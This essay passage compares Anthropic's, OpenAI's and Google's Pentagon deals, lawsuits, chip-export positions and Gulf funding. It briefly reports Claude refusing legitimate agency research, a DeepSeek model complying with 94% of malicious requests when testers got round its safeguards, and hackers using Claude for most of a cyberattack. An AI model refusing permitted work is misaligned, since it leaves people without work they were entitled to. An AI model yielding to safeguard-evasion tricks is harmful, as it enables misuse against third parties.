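OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the same day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claimed its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's, asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms, and opposed the supply-chain designation.

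The published clauses are weaker than the red lines. They allow "all lawful purposes". The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the clause prohibits nothing where those rules do not require it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike. The clause on automated decisions depends on existing rules in the same way.

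The original text prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could permit monitoring with some constraints. It also did not mention personal data bought from companies. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that it left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new forms of legal surveillance. The Decoder reports that other employees questioned the deal in public and that some customers left for Claude, which reached first place in Apple's App Store.

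OpenAI announced an amendment to its Pentagon agreement on 2 March. Under the amendment, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased data. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

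The amendment was a real improvement, but the word "intentionally" could still leave a significant gap. For example, an agency monitoring a foreign official might collect the messages of an American who writes to him. Because the agency did not set out to watch the American, the clause does not clearly prevent it from asking an AI system about those messages later. The ban also applies "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it adds nothing to those laws.

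OpenAI says the contract would hold the Pentagon to today's standards even if the law changed. The published clauses don't clearly show this. They cite the directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the weapons clause also refers to "Department policy" in general, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. That is probably true of a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its signals, but less clearly true of a drone that stays connected, or of software that picks targets in a data centre and sends the list to other machines.

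Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. That description was too harsh, because OpenAI could at least detect some violations. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and could enforce its limits only through the contract.

This makes the Pentagon's choice of partner rather odd. In the memo that justified the ban, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic had no technical means to do that once it had delivered a model. OpenAI says it runs and updates the filters on a system the Pentagon is using. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI not to interfere, or cared more about the words "all lawful purposes" than about technical access.

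### Google's agreement of 2026

Google followed in April 2026 with an agreement for classified work. The Information reported that the Pentagon could use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly includes a statement that the models are not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google gets no veto over lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. These terms come from press reports, so they are weaker evidence than the clauses OpenAI published.

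Hundreds of Google employees had asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. In March, Google and OpenAI employees had also filed, in their personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Staff opinion helped end Google's work on Maven in 2018. Eight years later, it changed some of OpenAI's contract language but did not keep Google out of classified work.

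### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law before her concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by trying to make "a public example" of a critic. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, and had written that "we are very close here".

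The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. The second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work as the government needs. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this openly when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

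The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. This was probably the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that also came up in California. Anthropic worked with that agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that refusals can get in the way of legitimate work, but it is poor evidence about Claude Gov because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model.

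Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of sabotage. Katsas's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, which trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argued in October that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

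The two rulings can be in effect at the same time. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that Lin's injunction against the broader measures is still in force. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

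Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

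Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 20 November. He told CNBC that its terms ruled out "battlefield management" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Judge Lin found that Anthropic had held out over only two uses, and RedState's account of the appeal ruling includes weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's stricter rules for ordinary customers.

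### Claude at the National Security Agency

In June 2026, press reports claimed that Anthropic's engineers were supporting offensive cyber operations at the NSA, part of the department that had blacklisted the company. The court record supports this only in part. Judge Lin cited news reports that the NSA began to deploy Claude Mythos Preview around April, and she found that Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. But the Mythos work she described was defensive, such as securing critical software, and her statement of facts does not mention engineers helping with attacks.

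If the reports are true, Anthropic broke neither of its two limits, which would show how much those limits leave out. The NSA attacks foreign computer systems, and attacks between states can escalate into war. Amodei has said that he wants democracies to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside, so the reported work would fit his views. But it would be hard to present Anthropic as a company that stays out of conflict. OpenAI's published agreement is stricter on this point because it excludes the NSA unless the two sides sign a new agreement.

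### The limits side by side

| Subject | Google, April 2026 (as reported) | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Anthropic, limits it kept in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes, subject to the clauses below | Most military and intelligence uses, including offensive cyber operations |
| Surveillance at home | Not meant for mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws | No mass surveillance of Americans |
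| Purchased personal data | No rule reported | No deliberate tracking of Americans | No separate rule |
| Autonomous weapons | Not meant for use without appropriate human oversight | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| Other automated decisions | No rule reported | None that existing rules reserve for a person | No separate rule |
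| Enforcement | No veto, and help with adjusting filters on request | OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff | The contract alone |

Anthropic's limit on weapons is the strictest because it applies whether or not the law requires human control. The surveillance limits of Anthropic and OpenAI are closer in strength than the publicity suggested. OpenAI's amended clause covers the deliberate tracking of a single American. Anthropic's limit covers only mass surveillance, but it has the advantage of not depending on what the law already forbids. None of the three companies protects foreigners from mass surveillance.

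None of them restricts war itself, either. Even under Anthropic's limits, a government could use AI to plan an invasion, provided that people controlled the weapons. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC.

### The price of each position

Anthropic took the largest risk. The Pentagon contract mattered little, since its full value was less than 1% of the revenue Anthropic later reported for the first nine months of 2026. The designation was far more dangerous, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue that year if the full ban stood. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the ban. Hegseth had made the threat to Amodei in person before Amodei refused, so Amodei must have known that refusing was risky.

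In the end Anthropic did well. Claude gained users from OpenAI, Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures, and the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The refusal was probably not just marketing. Amodei could not have counted on a favourable judge or on OpenAI's bad week, and a company that cared only about sales would probably have taken the deal OpenAI took.

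OpenAI gained the classified work but lost some customers and goodwill. It also gave up any business with the NSA under this agreement, at least for a time. Google gave up military work in 2018 and later reversed the policy behind that decision.

Amodei's limits match his stated ranking more closely than the other leaders' limits match theirs. In January 2026 he ranked democracies second among the actors who might use AI to seize power, and he said they must never use it for mass surveillance of their own people. A month later he risked billions of dollars to keep that rule. His limit on autonomous weapons is weaker evidence that he fears a seizure of power, because a chief executive who worried only about accidents could have set the same limit. He had argued in his essay that such weapons would give a few people too much power, but the reason he gave the Pentagon was that Claude was too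 unreliable for them.

Altman's agreement fits his ranking fairly well too. In July 2025 he worried most about a hostile actor getting superintelligence first, and OpenAI defends its agreement by saying the American military "absolutely needs" strong models against potential adversaries. At the United Nations he said he wanted democratic processes to settle the most important decisions, and a contract that defers to the law is one way to do that. The agreement fits less well with his 2023 answer to Senator Graham, in which he opposed drones that select their own targets. It allows OpenAI's models to direct such a drone if the rules don't require human control, although OpenAI says its cloud-only service makes this impossible.

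The comparison must be looser for Hassabis because he didn't control Google's contracts. His usual warning about "bad actors" does not obviously include a democratic government, so agreeing to trust the Pentagon does not contradict it. The 2018 pledge is harder to reconcile with Google's present position, since Hassabis made it himself. A weapon under real human control would be consistent with the pledge. But if the Pentagon decided that light supervision was enough for a weapon that chooses its own targets, Google would reportedly have no right to overrule that decision.

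## China, chips and Gulf money

A company's dealings with China and the Gulf monarchies show which foreign governments it is willing to strengthen. Amodei wants to end all sales of advanced chips to China, yet he has accepted investment from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Altman doubts that chip controls work, and OpenAI is planning a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Google has asked for lighter controls, and Hassabis has said little about them.

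### Why Amodei wants to withhold chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models in some respects and had apparently cost far less. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made them more important.

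He began by explaining that, other things being equal, a company that spends more on training gets a more capable model. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods also reduce the cost of reaching any given level, by a factor of about four each year, he guessed. He estimated that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, was only about as capable as a model that would have cost half as much to train as the best American models of a year earlier. Combined with a year of fourfold savings, that means V3 could have cost one-eighth as much as those models and still have been on trend.

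Amodei argued that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on smarter models. DeepSeek itself reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, and he guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many.

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but hiding $10 billion or $100 billion worth would be much harder. If export controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. If they failed, China would have it too, and Amodei did not expect the balance to last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a very large industrial base.

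He therefore also wanted to ban the H20, a chip that was still legal to sell to China. It is less efficient for training models but good at running finished ones. He added that he did not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI, only military dominance. Since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, China would presumably have to get those benefits indirectly, for example through new medicines.

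In his January 2026 essay, Amodei valued a lead because AI that builds AI might make it permanent and because it would give democracies a few years to take more care. These reasons support different uses of the lead. A government that believed the first country to automate AI research might stay ahead for good would want to automate it quickly, while one that wanted time for safety would delay that step, because it is where people are most likely to lose track of what the systems are doing. By September 2026, Amodei favored delay. That is consistent with supporting chip controls, but it means giving up some of the permanent advantage he had described in 2025.

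### What Anthropic told the Senate

Amodei's essays don't explain why the United States should concentrate on chips rather than on electricity or talent. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, explained this to a Senate subcommittee in December in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He said that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and that it produces far more graduates in science and engineering. Its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's. Washington can do little about these advantages, but it can withhold chips and the machines that make them.

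According to Chhabra, the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and factories produced perhaps a hundred times as many. He considered chip-making equipment a more durable form of leverage than finished chips. A country can stockpile or smuggle chips, but it struggles to produce its own in quantity without the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

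Chhabra asked the government not to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, and compared relaxing the controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization. Six days later Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

As evidence of the danger, Chhabra described a campaign that Anthropic had detected that September. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This is alarming, but it is better evidence for controlling access to American models than for controlling chips, because the hackers used Anthropic's hardware and did not need Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre.

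### Two versions of 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic set out its fullest case in *2028*, which describes two possible futures. In the good one, the United States closes the gaps in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has nothing similar to a 2028 American breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. Democracies set the rules for AI, and their lead deters aggression and gives them leverage in safety talks with Beijing.

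In the bad scenario, the US government leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by putting AI into its economy and armed forces faster. It also wins customers in poorer countries with cheap models and older chips, and its military hackers gain access to infrastructure in most of the world.

Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It said Chinese companies were still close behind despite their shortage of chips because they smuggle chips or rent them in other countries, and because they copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help, which is near the bottom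 of Anthropic's range.

Both gaps are a problem for Amodei's 2025 argument, in which he doubted that smuggling could reach $10 billion. Prosecutors have since charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is less than $10 billion, but it is only one alleged scheme. Chinese companies can also rent chips without hiding it. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres. American law allows this because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

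The company also connected chip controls with mass-casualty misuse. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety tests as of 2025. In American government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models for download, so anyone can remove whatever safeguards they have. Slowing these companies down would only delay the day when a terrorist can download a dangerous model, and the delay is useful only if governments use it to build defences.

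Anthropic's two scenarios leave out other possible futures. In the good one, the American government never abuses AI, although Amodei had ranked democracies second among the actors who might use it to seize power, and the Pentagon had recently punished Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance. China also doesn't react violently to falling behind, a possibility FP Analytics had warned about in 2025. An "overwhelming" American advantage might deter an attack once it exists, but the years when it is growing could be more dangerous.

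### The objections of Nvidia and others

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has called the controls a failure. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese chip companies the energy and government support to develop faster. A few months earlier, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had argued that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese engineers to write software that uses the ones they have more efficiently, so the controls may be speeding up China's progress instead of slowing it.

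The objection about efficiency is easier to answer. A better method multiplies what each chip can do, so if both sides learn it, a company with ten times as many chips keeps its tenfold advantage. Anthropic adds that finding such methods takes many experiments, which also need chips. Chinese executives seem to agree that the shortage hurts, and one said that access to the restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact. This is fairly credible, because a Chinese company that wants the controls lifted would do better to say they don't work.

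Huang has a stronger point about chip-making. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip-industry programmes years before the controls, and that those programmes have not closed the gap. Their timing shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls could still have made a difference. Before the controls, a Chinese AI company could ignore its government's wishes and buy from Nvidia. A company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which earns money from the sale and learns from the customer's complaints.

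Whether this matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If the next few years are decisive, as Amodei believes, it matters little that China's chip industry catches up in the 2030s instead of the 2040s. If powerful AI takes 20 years, the controls may have delayed China briefly and then left it in a stronger position. Amodei says he would refuse to sell the chips even on much longer timelines, because China is determined to build its own industry and sales would only help it in the meantime. But his argument treats China's determination as fixed, while Huang claims the controls increased it.

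The last objection is that if American companies stop selling chips to China, Chinese companies will take their place and the world will build on Chinese technology. Amodei compares this argument to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Anthropic has a better answer, which is that China makes too few chips to supply both itself and the world, so every American chip it buys frees a Chinese chip for export. Selling to China would then help Huawei win the foreign markets that Huang wants to protect. This argument is good while Chinese production is small, but it would weaken as production grew.

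### Who gains from the controls

Huang's opinion matches his interests, since the controls reduce Nvidia's sales. But they also help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers, of which Anthropic is one of the largest. Anthropic notes that Google and Amazon, which both own part of it and supply it with computing power, are making more of their own chips. Anthropic therefore depends less on Nvidia's goodwill than most AI companies do.

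Anthropic does depend somewhat on Nvidia, however. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two weeks later Chhabra asked the Senate to keep one of Nvidia's best-selling products out of China. A company that thought only about money might have stayed quiet. Amodei also kept arguing against the sales after Trump had approved them, which was unlikely to please the White House.

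OpenAI would gain just as much from weaker Chinese competitors, yet Altman has shown little enthusiasm for chip controls. In May 2025 he told senators he was glad the Trump administration was dropping a rule that limited chip sales to many countries, though he accepted that some limits were necessary. In August he told reporters his instinct was that chip controls don't work, because China could build its own factories or find another way around them. OpenAI's submission to the White House supported keeping the restrictions on China.

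If commercial interest fully explained Amodei's position, Altman should hold it too, but he has doubts. Their disagreement makes it more likely that Amodei's fear of authoritarian power accounts for part of the difference. Altman's doubts could also have a commercial explanation, since OpenAI wants to build data centres abroad and needs permission to export the chips.

### The price of refusing Chinese customers

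Chip controls mostly cost other companies money, but in September 2025 Anthropic gave up some of its own sales. It already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services.

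The figures for the cost all come from Anthropic. An unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reports that the company expected to lose some of this business to rivals. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) later put the forgone revenue at "several hundred million dollars", but did not say over what period. He was defending Anthropic against Hegseth at the time, so he had a reason to stress its sacrifices for national security.

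Anthropic's revenue was then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so if the executive's figure is annual, the ban cost roughly 4% to 6% of sales. That was a real sacrifice for a company losing money, though it looks smaller compared with the $33 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026.

The true cost may have been even lower. A lawyer quoted in TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest. Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reports that Ant Financial and other Chinese companies kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud providers. Anthropic moved to close these routes, but until it did, it was presumably still earning money from some of the customers it had banned.

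Anthropic openly said that the ban also had a commercial benefit. Without it, Chinese companies could use Claude to train their own models by distillation and then compete with American ones. Chhabra later asked Congress to consider similar restrictions on the whole industry. An industry-wide rule would make the ban more effective, because customers Anthropic refused couldn't turn to OpenAI instead. It would also stop rivals from profiting from Anthropic's restraint.

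Even with these caveats, the ban is the clearest case of any of the three companies giving up revenue to oppose authoritarian power abroad. Anthropic imposed it before any law required it to, and expected to lose the customers to competitors.

### Anthropic's money from the Gulf

Two months before the ban, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, a decision that is harder to reconcile with his warnings. In the Slack message, which WIRED obtained in July 2025, he wrote that this would "enrich dictators". He was not happy about it, but he thought it "pretty difficult" to run a company on the rule that bad people must never gain anything from its success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

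Amodei's reason was that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers. In 2024 the company had ruled out money from Saudi Arabia on national security grounds, but by 2025 its competitors were raising enormous sums in the region.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then invested in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, the same month the company banned Chinese-owned customers. In February 2026 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead a $30 billion round. Anthropic did not publish how much each fund invested.

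A month before that round, Amodei had ranked non-democratic countries with large data centres third among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. Qatar and the UAE are monarchies without competitive national elections, so either would fit this description if it hosted large data centres. But his ranking concerned data centres because a government can seize them and run the models in them, and he separated investment from infrastructure for the same reason in the message to his staff. As shareholders, the Gulf funds receive a share of Anthropic's profits and can't outvote its founders.

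The distinction is sound but does not entirely remove the problem. Amodei warned that investors gain a softer kind of influence when a company hopes they will also fund its next round. Anthropic might hesitate to criticise Emirati surveillance if it needed another $10 billion from Abu Dhabi. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Amodei gives the same reason for taking the money as for staying in the race, which is that others will do it anyway and a careful company can do more good at the front. This could be true in both cases, but it would also justify nearly any compromise that competitors had already made, so it needs a limit. His limit seems to be that autocracies may own some of the shares but should not house the largest computers.

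### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI has crossed that limit. In May 2025 it announced "OpenAI for Countries", a programme to help governments build data centres at home and offer their citizens versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. In return, the partner countries would invest in OpenAI's infrastructure in the United States. The first partner was the UAE, where OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several American and Japanese companies planned a cluster in Abu Dhabi that would use one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI also accepted money from MGX in 2024, well before Anthropic did.

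OpenAI said the programme would spread "democratic AI". It described this as AI that people can direct as they choose, that governments cannot use to amass control, and that companies develop in a competitive market. It argued that countries that did not build on American technology might build on that of authoritarian states.

Some of this argument is fairly strong. The UAE will buy AI from somebody, and a data centre that American companies help run under American export licences is probably safer than one full of Huawei chips. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that data centres in such countries could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them. He worries only about very large ones, but on balance he still recommends caution. Anthropic also wants the United States to export more AI, so the companies disagree mainly about where the biggest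 data centres should go.

The word "democratic" is harder to defend. Building a data centre in Abu Dhabi does not stop the Emirati government from using AI to amass control, and it could make that easier. To justify the word, OpenAI would need to set conditions on how the government may use the models and have some way to enforce them. Otherwise the programme spreads American AI, which may be worthwhile but is a different aim from spreading democratic AI.

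In July 2024 Altman described a contest between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, with China and Russia as the opponents. Ten months later OpenAI chose an autocracy as its first partner. The choice is consistent if he fears America's rivals more than undemocratic government. It fits his July 2025 answer at the Federal Reserve, when he described the dangerous state as "an adversary of the U.S." and did not mention governments using AI against their own people. It also fits his belief that abundance makes AI safer. However, a large foreign site gives hostile states another place to steal a model from, and such a theft could lead to the outcome Altman fears most.

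OpenAI has turned away some Chinese business too. It does not offer ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from connecting to its models. It did not say how much revenue it lost, but the loss was probably small because Chinese customers could still reach the models through Microsoft's cloud service in China. Chhabra told the Senate that, as far as Anthropic knew, no other leading developer had an ownership-based ban like Anthropic's.

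### Google's position

Google has more reasons than the others to want both open markets and strict controls. It designs its own AI chips and rents out computing power around the world, so it can lose customers because of export rules, and it objected to the January 2025 rule on those grounds. But it also has an interest in holding China back, because it competes with Chinese AI companies and owns part of Anthropic. Google has asked for "balanced" controls, which fits these mixed interests.

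Google closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010, after a cyberattack and years of censorship. It later worked on a censored search engine for China but abandoned it after its employees protested. It still earns money from China by selling advertising to Chinese companies that want customers abroad. In the Gulf, Google's cloud division has agreed to build an AI hub with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

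When Google withdrew from China in 2010, it gave up most of its business in what became the world's largest internet market. But it did so four years before it bought DeepMind, and for reasons unrelated to AI. Hassabis does not decide where Google sells advertising or computing power, so these decisions reveal little about how he ranks the risks. His silence on chips fits his habit of treating China as a participant in a future agreement. It also lets him avoid taking a side on a question on which Google's interests conflict.

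| Company | Stated view | Commercial interest | Costly act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sell no advanced chips to China; keep very large data centres out of autocracies where possible | Slower Chinese competitors and more chips for American buyers; Gulf capital | Barred majority Chinese-owned customers in 2025, at a cost it puts at several hundred million dollars |
| OpenAI | Keep limits on China, though Altman doubts that they work; spread "democratic AI" to partner countries | Slower Chinese competitors; permission to export chips to its foreign data centres; Gulf capital | Blocked developers in China in 2024, at an undisclosed and probably small cost |
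| Google | "Balanced" controls that burden American cloud companies less; little from Hassabis himself | Cloud customers abroad and Chinese advertisers, but also its own models and its stake in Anthropic | Left the mainland Chinese search market in 2010, for reasons unrelated to AI |

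## The charge that the warnings serve the companies' interests

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have something to gain from the policies they support on China. Critics say the companies also benefit from their warnings in general, and that they call AI dangerous because frightened lawmakers will write rules that suit them. If the critics are right, the leaders' rankings of dangers are partly business strategy and deserve less trust.

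### Fear as a way to write the rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was reacting to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

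Sacks had in mind a version of regulatory capture in which a safety law imposes fixed costs, such as lawyers, testers and reports. If these come to $5 million a year, Anthropic can easily afford them, but a start-up with $3 million in revenue will close. Anthropic then loses a little money and gets rid of a future competitor.

Two years earlier, in October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI, and warned that a few companies would end up controlling the technology. He was worried that regulation would hurt open models. If lawmakers believe that a terrorist could use a downloadable model to make a weapon, they may restrict the publishing of models, and customers will then have to rent AI from companies that keep their models closed.

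Another version of the charge is that talk of authoritarian rivals such as China makes AI seem like something the Pentagon must buy and makes safety laws seem to help Beijing. For example, in its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI used competition with China to argue for freer training on copyrighted material.

Critics can't use all of these charges against the same statement. Sacks accuses a company of wanting more regulation, while the complaint about China is that companies want less. A company could want strict rules for others and freedom for itself, but a critic would have to show that from the particular rules it supports.

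### Amodei's reply and the small-company exemption

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but could not wait for Congress, so it had supported California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

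The exemption is a good answer to Sacks. A start-up with $3 million in revenue has no obligations under SB 53, and by the time the law applies to it, it can afford to comply. The law could still help Anthropic against competitors of its own size. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so SB 53 required little new from it. But OpenAI and Google had published theirs too, so the law can't have given Anthropic much advantage over them.

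An earlier California bill, SB 1047, is a better test. It would have imposed safety requirements on AI systems that cost more than $100 million to build, and Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied hard against it, according to The Signal (2024). Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic also opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. However, after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that wanted high barriers would have welcomed the stricter bill from the start. Anthropic's record looks more like that of a company that wants rules it can accept, which is also self-interested but nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged.

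In 2023, Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that governments needed to discuss dangerous abilities before AI had them. LeCun's argument also fits Anthropic better than Google or OpenAI, which publish some open models themselves. Anthropic publishes none, so it has the most to gain from fear of open models.

The accusers have interests as well. Meta was giving its models away when LeCun made the charge, and Sacks came from an industry that invests in start-ups. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that term for the tactic of alleging regulatory capture to oppose regulation. These interests don't make LeCun or Sacks wrong, but if having an interest were enough to discredit a speaker, it would discredit both sides.

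Sales to government agencies make up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If Amodei talks about China to win government contracts, the talk has brought in little revenue. A company that compares its technology to a weapon also risks having a government regulate the technology like one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models worldwide because of cybersecurity concerns, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer until the department relented.

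### What 17 policy experts said

Wei and colleagues carried out one of the few systematic studies of how AI companies influence policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts from government, universities and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked the experts which outcomes would benefit companies but harm the public, and how companies were trying to achieve them, then sorted the answers into categories.

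Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that companies were building barriers to entry. One thought that developers had no reason to protect a market in which they weren't yet making money. The other said that such barriers don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, since hardly anyone could enter the market anyway.

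This counts against Sacks's version of the charge, but it is two years old, and part of the reasoning no longer holds because Anthropic now earns billions and so has a market to protect.

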